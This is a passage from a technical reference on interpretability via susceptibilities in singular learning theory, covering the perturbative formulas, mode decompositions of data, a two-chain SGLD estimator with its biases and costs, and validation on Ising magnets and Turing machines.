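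For example, take $H=2$, $T=1$, $g=0.5$, $c=2$ and $t=100$. The token's curvature equals the average curvature, so the first term is zero. The second is $0.5\times 1/4=0.125$. The covariance is therefore $-0.125/20{,}000$, or about $-6.25\times10^{-6}$, and the susceptibility is $+6.25\times10^{-6}$. If the observable were the loss on this token instead of the average loss, the covariance would be $0.5\times0.5/(2\times100)=0.00125$, 200 times as large in magnitude. Loss observables can thus detect features of the landscape that would not be visible from slopes alone, but the signal is much weaker.

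With many weights, the brackets contain sums over directions. The component loss also has no slope within the component's own weights, so its susceptibility is of order $1/t^2$ too. But the estimate for a component uses two sets of samples, and this adds a term. Let $\mathbb{E}_C$ be the average when only the component's weights vary, $\mathbb{E}$ the average when all weights vary, and $\mathrm{Cov}_C$ the covariance that belongs to $\mathbb{E}_C$. Without the ratio $Z_C/Z$, the susceptibility is

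$$-\mathrm{Cov}_C[K,f]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_C[K]\,\big(\mathbb{E}_C[f]-\mathbb{E}[f]\big).$$

$\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the same for every component, so it gives all the columns of the response matrix a shared profile across tokens. At a bowl-shaped minimum, $\mathbb{E}_C[K]$ is about $d_C/2t$ for a component with $d_C$ weights, and for a large component the added term can be much larger than the covariance. Two heads may therefore have similar columns even if their functions differ.

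### Testing the cubic-term argument

Elliott and Murfet also conclude from the $1/t^2$ formula that the structured responses Baker and colleagues observed are "direct evidence" of a non-zero cubic term. If the loss were exactly quadratic, $T$ would be zero and only the curvature term would remain. They set that term aside because it averages to zero over the data, and they say it carries no structural information.

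The conclusion does not follow from the formula. (The rest of this subsection is this reference's own analysis.) The curvature term does average to zero, since $H$ is the average of the tokens' curvatures, but so does the cubic term, because the tokens' slopes cancel at the minimum. Both have to, since per-token susceptibilities average to zero over the training distribution. Patterns in a response matrix consist of differences between tokens, which can exist even when the average is zero.

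A quadratic example shows that the curvature term can produce such differences by itself. Let $L=w^2$. Half of the tokens (type A) have loss $1.5w^2$, and the other half (type B) have loss $0.5w^2$, apart from constants. There is no cubic term, and no token has a slope at the minimum. At $t=100$, each type A token has a susceptibility of $-2.5\times10^{-5}$ and each type B token has $+2.5\times10^{-5}$. These values are exact and four times the size of the cubic response in the earlier example. A plot would show two separate clusters.

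The same thing happens with more than one component. Suppose the network has two "heads" of one weight each, with $L=v_1^2+v_2^2$. The loss on type A is $1.5v_1^2+0.5v_2^2$, and the loss on type B is $0.5v_1^2+1.5v_2^2$. Again with $t=100$, and leaving out $Z_C/Z$, the susceptibilities are:

| | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | $-3.75\times10^{-5}$ | $+3.75\times10^{-5}$ |
| Type B | $+3.75\times10^{-5}$ | $-3.75\times10^{-5}$ |

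The matrix correctly pairs type A with head 1 and type B with head 2, because each type's loss is more sensitive to the weight of the head it is paired with. So the curvature term contains information about which tokens depend on which weights.

The mistake seems to come from treating a susceptibility as the rate of change of a learning coefficient. Elliott and Murfet are right that the learning coefficient of a non-degenerate model does not change with the data at leading order, but the model's susceptibilities can still be non-zero. In the one-weight example with $L=w^2$, the susceptibility for tokens of type A is $-1/(4t^2)$, which comes entirely from the curvature term.

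The cubic term of a real transformer's loss is almost certainly not zero, since only a very special function would lack one. It remains unknown how much each term contributes to the measured patterns. Repeating the measurement at another value of $t$ would not separate the two terms, because both shrink as $1/t^2$. One could instead compute the slopes and curvatures of individual tokens in a network small enough to allow it, then check which predict the susceptibilities.

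### Degenerate minima

All of these formulas divide by the curvature, so they fail when the loss has directions of zero curvature. The covariance is still well defined, provided that the prior or the Gaussian pull keeps the posterior from spreading without limit. For example, the one-dimensional loss $w^4$ has zero curvature at its minimum, so the classical influence function is undefined there, but the posterior variance of $w$ is about $0.338/\sqrt{t}$. At $t=100$ this is 0.034, compared with 0.005 for the loss $w^2$. Making $t$ a hundred times larger divides the variance by ten for $w^4$ and by a hundred for $w^2$. The way a covariance changes with $t$ therefore reflects the shape of the minimum, even where the Hessian cannot describe it.

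Responses to data can be larger here as well. Suppose that $L=w^4$ and that moving away from the minimum raises the loss on half of the tokens by $w^2$ and lowers it on the other half by $w^2$, relative to the average. The two effects cancel in the overall loss, which stays very flat. The covariance of $K$ with the centred loss of a token in the first half is about $0.169/t^{3/2}$, or $1.7\times10^{-4}$ at $t=100$. For the same centred loss in the bowl $w^2$, it would be $5\times10^{-5}$. Susceptibilities are therefore especially good at detecting directions in which the network can improve on one kind of token while getting worse on another.

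The choice of observable matters more where the loss is completely flat. In the toy network with output $abx$, the loss is at its minimum everywhere on the curve $ab=1$. If the observable is the weight $a$, its average depends largely on how far the prior allows $a$ to move along the curve, which is unrelated to the data. Elliott and Murfet therefore recommend observables that are zero at every minimum. The excess loss $K$ is zero there by definition. The component loss is zero at the minima where every weight outside the component has its trained value.

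A single token's loss equals its trained value at every minimum only if all the minima give the same predictions. This holds when the network can represent the data distribution exactly, but that is a strong assumption for a small language model trained on human text.

In the general theory, one can choose coordinates near $w^*$ in which the loss is a quadratic bowl in some directions plus a function of the other directions that begins with cubic or higher terms. The Laplace expansion handles the quadratic part. For the remaining function, Watanabe's theory uses a resolution of singularities, a change of coordinates that turns the function into a product of powers. One result is that, as $t$ grows, $t\langle K\rangle$ approaches the learning coefficient, which is 1/4 for $w^4$ and 1/2 for $w^2$. Elliott and Murfet do not give a counterpart of the $1/t^2$ formula for the degenerate case, so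 for real networks the theory provides a principle for choosing observables but no explicit list of the features that a susceptibility measures.

Experiments on small degenerate models give some support for using response functions in this setting. *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models* (2026) studies models whose degeneracy comes from symmetry, algebraic constraints or redundant parameters, and reports that susceptibilities peaked near changes in the structure of the posterior. These experiments varied the temperature rather than the data, so they do not test the link between components and patterns.

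### Modes: a definition of patterns

Linking a network's components to patterns in its data requires a definition of a pattern that does not depend on the network. Baker and colleagues take theirs from Chen and Murfet's *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025). For contexts of a fixed length, the next-token probabilities $q(y|x)$ form a table with one column per context and one row per possible next token. A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this table as a sum of simpler tables. Each one combines a pattern across contexts with a pattern across next tokens, and a number called the singular value gives its strength. These pairs of patterns are the modes of the data distribution.

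Gordon and colleagues work through a small case with three equally common contexts, all of which end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a new line always follows the second, and the third is ambiguous. If the ambiguous context is equally likely to continue either way, the table is:

| Next token | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised word | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
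| New line | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Weighting each context by the square root of its frequency and then taking the SVD gives two modes, with singular values of about 0.71 and 0.58. The first combines both continuations and applies equally to all three contexts. The second contrasts a capitalised word with a new line, and it is positive for context 1, negative for context 2 and zero for context 3, the ambiguous one. It remains zero for context 3 even if that context's probabilities are unequal.

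Chen and Murfet found modes in real text that involve punctuation, infinitives and new lines. They also argue that LLC estimates are insensitive to modes below a certain strength. Susceptibilities depend on the same kind of sampling, so weak patterns may be hard to detect with them too.

To connect modes with susceptibilities, Baker and colleagues consider a probe that changes $q(y|x)$ but leaves the frequencies of the contexts alone. The change in the table is then a sum over pairs of patterns, each joining one context pattern to one continuation pattern. (The two need not come from the same mode.) The change in loss $\Delta L$ is a sum over the same pairs with the same coefficients, and so is the covariance of $\Delta L$ with any observable. For a set of datasets and a set of components, this gives a product of two tables:

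$$X = CP.$$

Here $X$ is the response matrix, and $C$ is a matrix rather than a component. Each row of $C$ lists how much one dataset adds or removes of each pair of patterns. Each column of $P$ lists how strongly one component responds to each pair. The data alone determine $C$, while $P$ depends on the network but not on the datasets that researchers use as probes.

The factorisation is the main reason for applying PCA and similar methods to the response matrix. If the components respond strongly to only a few patterns, most of the variation in $X$ should lie in a few directions, and those directions should contain information about the patterns. But researchers measure only $X$. Computing $C$ would require all the modes of the true distribution, which are unknown, and computing $P$ would require probes that change one mode at a time.

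$X$ alone does not determine the other two tables, because for any invertible matrix $A$ of the right size, $CA$ and $A^{-1}P$ have the same product as $C$ and $P$. PCA resolves this ambiguity by choosing directions at right angles, but the theory does not require the network's responses to different patterns to be at right angles. The number of components also limits what can be recovered, since a response matrix for sixteen heads has at most sixteen independent directions, far fewer than the patterns in a large body of text. Baker and colleagues therefore claim only that such methods may recover combinations of modes, or a coarse version of them.

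The assumption about contexts is a more serious restriction. Moving from general text to computer code changes both what follows a given context and which contexts occur. The derivation of $X=CP$ does not cover the second change, so it does not strictly apply to the dataset probes in the experiments.

### Tokens that follow their contexts for the same reason

Gordon and colleagues later proved a version for single tokens without this restriction. They define the propensity $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ as the value of context $x$ in context pattern $\alpha$ multiplied by the value of token $y$ in continuation pattern $\beta$. In the example, a capitalised word after context 1 has a propensity of 0.71 for the first mode and 0.87 for the contrast. After the ambiguous context, the same word has a propensity of 0.71 for the first mode and zero for the contrast.

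The loss on one token in one context is exactly a sum over pairs of patterns, with the propensities as coefficients. Taking covariances gives the mode decomposition theorem,

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi,$$

where $\chi_{xy}$ is the token's susceptibility vector, $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the vector of the components' responses to one pair of patterns, and $\bar\chi$ is the same for every token. The propensities depend only on the data, and the responses $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ do not depend on the token.

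If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their propensities should be similar for the patterns that matter, and the theorem then implies that their susceptibility vectors are close together. Gordon and colleagues suggest that this explains the clusters of related tokens they found in a language model with 14 million weights.

Clustering depends on a hypothesis beyond the theorem, that the network responds strongly to a limited number of modes and weakly to the rest. The theorem only rewrites each token's loss in terms of modes, and a similar formula would hold for any other complete set of mutually perpendicular patterns. If one counts all the modes, the propensity vectors of any two different tokens in context are at right angles, however alike the tokens are. Two tokens can be close only when one disregards the modes that separate them. The hypothesis is plausible for a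 small network, which cannot learn every regularity in its training data, but it needs evidence from measurement.

Gordon and colleagues also say that a cluster should correspond to one recognisable pattern when the context and the token each match only a few patterns and pairs from the same mode outweigh mixed pairs. The second condition is strict. Because a propensity is a product, the product of the values for two modes equals the product of the values for the two mixed pairs, so mixed pairs can be negligible only if a single mode accounts for nearly everything. Even in a very clear case, the capitalised word after context 1, the mixed propensities are 0.71 and 0.87, the same as the unmixed ones. A real cluster is therefore more likely to reflect a mixture of modes than a single one.

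The theorem also implies that two tokens will have almost the same susceptibility vector if they differ only in modes that the measured components do not respond to. Similar vectors may therefore mean that the network has not learned the difference between the tokens, or that the difference involves components that were not measured.

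## Estimation: sampling near a trained network

The formulas so far use exact averages over a posterior, which nobody can compute for a neural network. Elliott and Murfet's primer, *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, lists three approximations that make the calculation practical. Researchers measure losses on a finite sample of text instead of the whole data distribution. They handle the delta function by varying one component's weights and holding the others fixed. They average over a few hundred sampled networks instead of the whole posterior.

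### The procedure

The calculation for one component goes as follows:

1. Take the trained network $w^*=(u^*,v^*)$ and record its loss on a sample of training text.
2. Run SGLD from there on the component's weights $v$, keeping all other weights clamped at $u^*$. This run is the component chain.
3. Run SGLD again from the same starting point on all the weights. This run is the full chain.
4. For each network drawn from either chain, record the average loss $L_n$ and the loss on every token under study.
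5. Combine the recorded losses with the two-chain formula given below.

Each component needs its own component chain, but one full chain serves them all.

A step of the component chain changes the weights by

$$v_{j+1} = v_j - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big[n\beta\,\nabla_v L_m(u^*,v_j) + \gamma\,(v_j-v^*)\Big] + \eta_j.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the step size, $L_m$ is the loss on a small random batch of $m$ examples, and $\eta_j$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\epsilon$, drawn separately for each weight. The gradient term moves the weights downhill, the $\gamma$ term pulls them back towards their trained values, and the noise keeps them moving. If the steps were infinitely small and the gradients exact, the run would spend time in each region in proportion to its probability under the local posterior. Real runs take finite steps and use noisy gradients, so they only approximate the posterior.

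### Why there are two chains

Write $K$ for the excess loss $L-L(w^*)$ and $f$ for the centred loss of one token, $\ell_{xy}-L$. Giving the token more weight changes the loss to $L+hf$. The average of the component loss is then a ratio of two integrals:

$$\langle\phi_C\rangle_h = \frac{\int K(u^*,v)\,e^{-n\beta(L+hf)(u^*,v)}\,\pi(u^*,v)\,dv}{\int e^{-n\beta(L+hf)(w)}\,\pi(w)\,dw}.$$

The delta function has reduced the numerator to an integral over the component's weights. The denominator still runs over all the weights, because it normalises the full posterior. Differentiating the numerator therefore gives an average over the component posterior, and differentiating the denominator gives an average over the full one:

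$$\chi = -\frac{Z_C}{Z}\Big(\mathbb{E}_C[Kf]-\mathbb{E}_C[K]\,\mathbb{E}[f]\Big).$$

Baker and colleagues drop the ratio $Z_C/Z$ and replace each average with an average over draws. With $r$ networks $w_j$ from the component chain and $r'$ networks $w'_j$ from the full chain, the estimate is

$$\hat\chi = -\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}K(w_j)f(w_j) + \left(\frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r}K(w_j)\right)\left(\frac{1}{r'}\sum_{j=1}^{r'}f(w'_j)\right),$$

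where $L_n$ takes the place of $L$ in both $K$ and $f$.

Using the component chain for everything would avoid running the full chain, but it would measure the response of a network in which only this component can learn and everything else is frozen. That response is reasonable to measure, though it differs from the susceptibility as defined.

### What the full chain contributes

The two quantities differ by the added term described earlier, $\mathbb{E}_C[K]\,(\mathbb{E}[f]-\mathbb{E}_C[f])$, which comes from adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_C[K]\,\mathbb{E}_C[f]$ in the two-chain formula. It is the component's mean excess loss times the gap between the two chains' means of the token's centred loss. (This subsection's derivation and conclusions are this reference's own.) The usual explanation of expression and suppression applies only to the rest of the estimate, which is minus the covariance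 within the component chain. The added term comes from the ratio $Z_C/Z$, which also changes with the data. If networks that keep the trained $u^*$ predict a token better than typical networks from the full chain, giving the token more weight raises the posterior density at $u^*$. That raises the average of $\phi_C$ even if the component's own behaviour is unrelated to the token.

In the earlier example with three sampled networks, the two chains had the same mean, so the added term was zero. Suppose instead that token A's centred loss averages 1.3 over the full chain and 1.2 over the component chain, and that token B's averages 0.8 and 0.9 respectively.

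| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the covariance | $-0.0027$ | $+0.0013$ |
| Full-chain mean minus component-chain mean | $+0.1$ | $-0.1$ |
| Added term (mean excess loss is 0.02) | $+0.0020$ | $-0.0020$ |
| Estimate | $-0.0007$ | $-0.0007$ |

The two tokens now have the same susceptibility, although their covariances have opposite signs. If token A's full-chain mean were 1.4, its estimate would be positive.

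The added term is probably often the larger one. At a bowl-shaped minimum without the Gaussian pull, the excess loss of a component with learning coefficient $\lambda$ has mean $\lambda/n\beta$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{\lambda}/n\beta$. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two variables' standard deviations, so the added term is larger whenever the gap between the chains' means exceeds the standard deviation of $f$ within the component chain divided by $\sqrt{\lambda}$. For $\lambda=25$, a gap of more than one-fifth of that standard deviation is enough.

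The gap is also likely to be similar for all components. A component chain moves only a small part of the network, so the token's centred loss stays fairly close to its value in the trained network. The full chain moves every weight and may change that loss a lot. The gap then mostly measures how much noise throughout the network harms the prediction of this token, compared with the average token. Noise can raise the loss most on tokens that the trained network predicts almost perfectly, and only a little on tokens that it can hardly predict. We would therefore expect positive values for predictable tokens and negative values for unpredictable ones in every column of the response matrix.

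A positive value in the matrix for a predictable token is therefore weak evidence that a head opposes it, and a profile shared by all the heads is weak evidence that they do the same job. In the model that Baker and colleagues studied, all sixteen heads have similar loadings on the first principal component, and the shared profile could account for much of that component. Reporting the covariance and the added term separately would test this without further sampling.

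### The missing factor and standardisation

The ratio $Z_C/Z$ is the posterior density at $u^*$, and nobody computes it because it is so large. If the loss were completely flat and only the pull of $\gamma=300$ held the weights in place, each clamped weight would contribute a factor of about 6.9. With three million clamped weights, the ratio would have about 2.5 million digits. The ratio also depends on the component, since each component leaves a different set of weights clamped.

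Elliott and Murfet call the version without this ratio the renormalised susceptibility. All of a component's values then differ from the defined ones by the same unknown factor. Standardising the component's column, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, cancels this factor but also removes real differences in how strongly components respond. If a head barely responds to any token, dividing by its small standard deviation enlarges its values, and the sampling noise in them, to the same scale as any other head's.

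Standardising the columns does not remove the profile that the full chain contributes, because that profile varies from token to token. In their work on susceptibility clusters, Gordon and colleagues standardised each column and then subtracted from each token's values the mean over all components. This removes most of the shared profile if it has about the same weight in every standardised column.

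It also changes what the signs mean. Suppose a token has standardised values of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 for three heads, all of which count as suppression. Subtracting their mean gives $-0.2$, 0 and $+0.2$, so the head that had 1.8 now shows expression. After this step, a head's sign is relative to the other heads in the matrix, so adding or removing components can reverse it. The signs in Gordon and colleagues' work are therefore not directly comparable with those in *Structural Inference*, where Baker and colleagues standardised only the columns.

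### Consistency in large samples

Even with perfect sampling, the estimate uses the empirical loss where the definition uses the population loss. *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) proves that the difference between the renormalised susceptibility computed from data and its population counterpart tends to zero in probability as $n\beta\to\infty$ and $\beta\to 0$. With one more mild condition, the estimator is also asymptotically unbiased. The proof requires a bounded space of weights, a loss that depends analytically on them, and finite fourth moments. It does not require an invertible Hessian, so it covers singular models, and it allows the component loss as an observable.

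A bowl-shaped minimum shows why $\beta$ has to shrink. The minimum of the empirical loss lies at a distance of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the minimum of the population loss, and the posterior has a width of order $1/\sqrt{n\beta}$, so the ratio of distance to width is of order $\sqrt\beta$. If $\beta$ stays at 1, both shrink at the same rate, and the distance never becomes small compared with the width. Setting $\beta=1/\log n$ meets both conditions, but the ratio falls slowly, and $\sqrt\beta$ is still 0.27 for a million examples.

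The theorem is weaker for the component loss than it may seem. If $w^*$ is a minimum, the component's excess loss tends to zero as $n\beta$ grows, and so does its renormalised susceptibility. An estimator that always returned zero would therefore satisfy the same conclusion. A practical guarantee would have to bound the error relative to the size of the susceptibility, which convergence of the difference to zero does not do on its own. (This objection is also this reference's own.) The theorem is more informative for observables whose susceptibilities do not vanish in the limit, such as the loss on a token whose predicted probability differs between minima.

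The estimator can also be justified without taking a limit. As with the Bayesian influence function, $-\beta$ times the covariance of an observable with a token's loss is the rate at which the observable's average changes as that token gets more weight in the dataset. Elliott and Murfet note in the primer that this relation is exact for any sample size and any shape of minimum. So the empirical covariance has a definite meaning for the dataset at hand, whether or not it is close to the population value.

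Neither argument covers the sampling itself. The theorem assumes exact posterior averages, and Elliott and Murfet say they do not address the bias from SGLD. They cite earlier work showing that SGLD with a constant step size settles into a distribution that differs from the posterior. The theorem also assumes a prior fixed in advance, but the Gaussian pull is centred on weights trained on the data.

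### Settings for the small model

For their model with three million weights, Baker and colleagues used $\epsilon=0.001$, $n\beta=30$, $\gamma=300$ and four chains. They took 200 draws per chain, with batches of 64, to measure responses to whole datasets, and 100 draws per chain, with batches of 16, to measure responses to single tokens. If $n$ is the million texts in the training sample, then $\beta$ is 0.00003, which is small, but an $n\beta$ of 30 is far from infinity. Baker and colleagues consider sampling quality the main limitation of their method, and say that the effect of the SGLD settings on the estimates is poorly understood.

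Some of that effect can be calculated for a quadratic loss. (The calculations in the rest of this subsection are this reference's own, apart from the check on whole datasets.) In a direction with curvature $H$, each step removes a fraction

$$a=\frac{\epsilon}{2}\,(n\beta H+\gamma)$$

of the displacement from the centre. With these settings, $a$ is 0.15 in a flat direction. Successive positions then have a correlation of 0.85, which falls to about 0.2 after ten steps. If one records a draw at every step, 400 such draws contain about as much information about a covariance as 100 independent ones. The standard error of an estimated correlation is then about 0.1, so the estimate for a single token cannot distinguish a weak link from none.

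These errors are also not independent across tokens, because all the tokens use the same sampled networks. Two tokens whose losses rise and fall together over the draws will have similar errors. Sampling noise can therefore produce groups of related tokens in a column even if the component has no link to them. Running more chains and repeating the analysis would expose such groups, but adding more tokens would not.

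Random error seems modest after averaging over a dataset. Baker and colleagues found that averaged per-token values closely matched direct measurements on whole datasets, even though the number of draws and the batch size differed. But both measurements used the same step size, temperature and pull, so the comparison could not detect a bias caused by these settings.

A finite step size inflates the sampled variance, most of all in steep directions. The inflation factor is $1/(1-a/2)$, which is 1.08 in a flat direction and 1.8 where the curvature is 50. If the curvature exceeds about 123, $a$ is greater than 2, so each step overshoots the centre and lands further from it than it started, and the run diverges.

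The Gaussian pull can even reverse a sign. Take the one-weight example from the theory, with curvature 2, third derivative 1 and a token whose loss has slope 0.5 and the same curvature as the average loss. At $n\beta=30$ and without the pull, the within-chain part of its susceptibility is about $+6.9\times10^{-5}$. With $\gamma=300$ it is $-1.3\times10^{-6}$. The cause is the cubic term, whose contribution to the covariance is approximately

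$$gT\sigma^4\left(\frac{1}{2}-n\beta H\sigma^2\right),\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{n\beta H+\gamma},$$

where $g$ is the slope of the token's loss and $T$ is the third derivative of the average loss. This changes sign where the curvature equals $\gamma/n\beta$, which is 10 in these experiments. In flatter directions, the cubic term has the opposite effect from the one that the theory gives without the pull. The curvature term becomes smaller but keeps its sign. An expression or suppression label can thus depend on $\gamma$, and measuring the same tokens at several values of $\gamma$ would show how often it does.

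Trained weights are also not exact minima, since training stops after a set number of steps. Elliott and Murfet point out that all applications of singular learning theory to neural networks share this gap. It could matter more for susceptibilities than for other quantities, because the covariance of the component loss is small only where the average loss has no slope. In the same example, a slope of 0.01 in the average loss at $w^*$ would add about $-1.2\times10^{-5}$ to the susceptibility, roughly nine times its earlier value. A stronger pull preserves more of this slope, because it keeps the samples from moving to the true minimum. In a direction where the loss curves downwards, the pull at these settings holds the weights near $w^*$ only if the curvature is at most 10 in magnitude.

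### Tests with known answers

A more direct way to judge a sampler is to run it on a model where the right answer is known. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) builds such a benchmark from deep linear networks. According to the paper, existing theorems do not help here because most guarantees for SGLD assume that the gradient of the loss grows at most linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so its gradient breaks this assumption when there are two or more layers.

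Sampling can diverge on the one-dimensional loss $w^4$. With $\epsilon=0.001$, $n\beta=30$ and no pull, each step subtracts $0.06w^3$ from $w$. This is a tiny correction near zero, but beyond about 5.8 it is more than twice $w$. The weight then jumps to the other side of zero and ends up further out, and the next step takes it further still. A run that starts at the minimum may never get that far, which would be one reason local sampling can work where the global theory fails. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider it an open problem to explain what keeps real sampling runs in a region where they work.

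Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark compares estimates of the local learning coefficient with exact values that follow from theorems by Aoyagi and by Lehalleur and Rimányi. Lau and colleagues had used deep linear networks for the same purpose, but they compared each estimate with the smallest coefficient that any optimal network of that shape can have, which is only a lower bound on the particular network's coefficient. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated networks whose own coefficients they could calculate. Their most degenerate networks had about 100,000 to 100 million weights. They also tested less degenerate ones with up to about 10,000 weights, for which the exact calculation is much harder.

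All five samplers tested could produce estimates that were right on average at some step size. For plain SGLD, though, a significant fraction of runs diverged at the step sizes that gave the right average. Two variants that adapt the step for each weight, RMSProp-SGLD and an Adam-like version, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and more often ranked networks correctly by complexity. Both take smaller steps for weights with large recent gradients, which reduces overshooting in steep directions.

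Every sampler was biased. Plain SGLD estimated the coefficients of the less degenerate networks accurately but consistently underestimated those of the most degenerate ones. The two adaptive samplers overestimated the coefficients of the less degenerate networks, though their estimates varied less between runs. These biases could distort a comparison between two parts of a network if one is more degenerate than the other.

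Hitchcock and Hoogland also estimated learning coefficients for single attention heads in a four-layer transformer trained on the Pile. The true values are unknown, so they could only compare how stable the estimates were. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves over the course of training, and plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD failed and returned no number, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate value with no sign of error.

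This matters for *Structural Inference*, where Baker and colleagues used plain SGLD. It means that a reasonable-looking value from plain SGLD is weak evidence of good sampling, though their estimates may still be right, since the transformers and settings differ. Repeating the measurements with RMSProp-SGLD would be a useful check.

Success on the benchmark would not be enough to validate a susceptibility estimate either. The learning coefficient depends on the average loss, to which all directions in weight space contribute, so a sampler that spreads too far in some directions and not far enough in others can still get the total right. Those errors can still distort a susceptibility, because different tokens are sensitive to different weights. A closer test would compare estimated covariances with exact ones, component by component, in a model where both can be calculated.

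### Computing costs

Baker and colleagues estimate the cost of one checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from one point in training, as

$$m\,S\,(T+kF),$$

where $m$ is the number of components, $S$ is the number of draws (around 100), $T$ is the cost of a training step, $k$ is the number of probe datasets and $F$ is the cost of running the model forward once. (They write $C$ for the number of draws, and here $T$ is a cost and not a third derivative.) The factor $m$ is the main obstacle to using larger models, because each component needs its own samples.

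For the small model, the measurements on whole datasets took ten A100 processors about 20 hours each, or about 200 processor-hours for 29 checkpoints. The per-token measurements at the end of training took sixteen A100s 50 hours each, or 800 processor-hours, spread over four separately trained copies of the model. The sample included about 164,000 tokens from each dataset.

They also measured all 384 attention heads in each of two larger language models from the Pythia family. Measuring one checkpoint cost around \$2,000 for the model with 410 million weights (about \$5 per head) and \$5,000 for the one with 1.4 billion (about \$13 per head). Following a model through training means paying this for each checkpoint, and Baker and colleagues say the total is typically close to the cost of training the model. Preliminary work suggested to them that measuring a fraction of the heads might be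 enough, which would reduce the cost in proportion.

They see no practical barrier to studying models with ten billion weights. Two of them, Hoogland and Murfet, were on a team that has already estimated learning coefficients for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. But the formula for the compute required treats the number of draws as roughly constant. If larger models need more draws for the same accuracy, or several runs to find a suitable step size, they will require more compute than the formula predicts.

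## Tests on small systems that can be checked independently

Nobody knows in advance which heads in a language model go with which patterns, so researchers can't check the model's response matrix against a known answer. They have therefore also measured susceptibilities in smaller systems where they know part of the answer, such as a magnet whose layout they chose or a program whose rules they can all read.

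### Regions of a magnet

The magnet is the walled 20-by-20 grid used earlier to explain covariance, with spins of $+1$ or $-1$. Physicists call this kind of magnet an Ising model, and it involves no learning. One spin, the probe, stands in for a token, and the total spin of a region, called its magnetisation, stands in for a component's loss. By the covariance identity, $\beta$ times the covariance between the probe spin and the region's magnetisation is the rate at which that magnetisation would change with a magnetic field applied to the probe alone.

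Elliott and Murfet drew 20,000 samples at each temperature and divided the probe's covariance with its own half by its covariance with the other half. This ratio peaked above 25 near $\beta=0.35$ and fell towards one near the critical value of about 0.44.

Distance explains part of this contrast, which Elliott and Murfet attribute to the wall. The exact solution of the Ising model on an infinite grid gives the correlation length, the distance over which the link between two spins weakens by a factor of about 2.7. It is 2.6 sites at $\beta=0.35$ and 12 at $\beta=0.42$, while each half of the grid is about ten columns wide. So even without a wall, a spin in the middle of the left half would vary mostly with its own half at 0.35 and with both halves near the critical point. A rough calculation for a grid with no wall gives a ratio of about 7 at 0.35. The grid also wraps around, so the two halves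 touch along their outer edges in all twenty rows. Near the critical point, much of the link between them probably runs across those edges rather than through the gap. A run without the wall would show how much the wall contributes.

The peak at 0.35 probably reflects the limits of sampling. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the covariance with the far half vanishes, while the covariance with the near half approaches 1, the variance of the probe spin. The exact ratio therefore grows without limit, but a finite sample cannot measure such a small denominator.

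Sampling had a larger effect on the other side of the critical point, where both measured covariances fell to almost zero although the true ones are large. At low temperatures nearly all the spins agree, and "all up" is as likely as "all down", so the true covariances approach the numbers of spins in the two halves, roughly 200 and 180. The simulation got stuck in one of these two states, so it produced hardly any variation. Elliott and Murfet compare this to the local posterior of a neural network, which stays near one solution by design.

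Their second layout has solid walls around the edge and three regions. Region A fills the left half, B the upper right and C the lower right. A wall separates B from C, but both are open to A. Two probes in each region gave these covariances at $\beta=0.44$:

| Probe | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper part of A | own region | 15 | 3 |
| Lower part of A | own region | 4 | 13 |
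| B (two probes) | 11 to 16 | own region | 0 to 1 |
| C (two probes) | 11 to 16 | 0 to 1 | own region |

The largest entry in each row is the one for the probe's own region, and these entries all lie between 25 and 41. The near-zero entries correspond to the wall between B and C. The two probes in A differ as their positions would suggest. The contrast also persisted close to the critical temperature, where it had disappeared in the first layout, so no single temperature is best for every structure.

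Region size also matters. A has 162 spins, about twice as many as B. The upper probe's covariance with A is between 25 and 41, or 0.15 to 0.25 per spin, and its covariance with B is 0.19 per spin. The probe may therefore be linked as strongly per spin to B as to A, its own region, and it is grouped with A in the raw matrix partly because A is large. Components of a neural network also differ in size, which is another reason to compare their profiles rather than their raw values.

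These experiments show that covariances can reveal which parts of a system belong together, but they don't test most of the steps that researchers add for neural networks. A magnetisation is a simple sum, whereas the component loss requires clamped weights, two sets of samples and a Gaussian pull. A probe spin also lies inside one of the regions, while a token isn't located in any attention head. Even a perfect result on the lattice would therefore not show whether a head's column reflects what the head does.

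### Programs whose rules are known

A Turing machine comes closer to that question because it computes something and its rules are visible. It reads one symbol at a time from a tape. For each combination of symbol and internal state, a table of rules determines what to write, which state comes next and which way to move. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) treats the entries of this table as the components.

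A table of fixed rules has no slopes and no nearby alternatives, so they place it in a larger space of noisy machines, using a learning problem from *Programs as Singularities* (2025). In this space each entry is a probability distribution over possible values, as if the machine sometimes misread its own rules. Let $h_x(w)$ be the probability that the noisy machine $w$ gives the wrong answer on input $x$ after a fixed number of steps. (This $h$ has nothing to do with the size of a data shift.) The loss is the average squared error probability,

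$$H(w)=\sum_x q(x)\,h_x(w)^2,$$

which is zero for a machine that is always right. The posterior and the component loss have the same form as before, with $H$ in place of $L$.

The minima of $H$ can be degenerate, like those of a neural network. *Programs as Singularities* describes a pair of errors in which a machine wrongly writes an A and fails to move on, so it then reads the A it just wrote. If neither error alone changes the answer, the loss grows as the product of their squared probabilities, and the Hessian is zero in both directions. Snikkers and colleagues also construct a minimal example in which a susceptibility detects an error that the Hessian misses.

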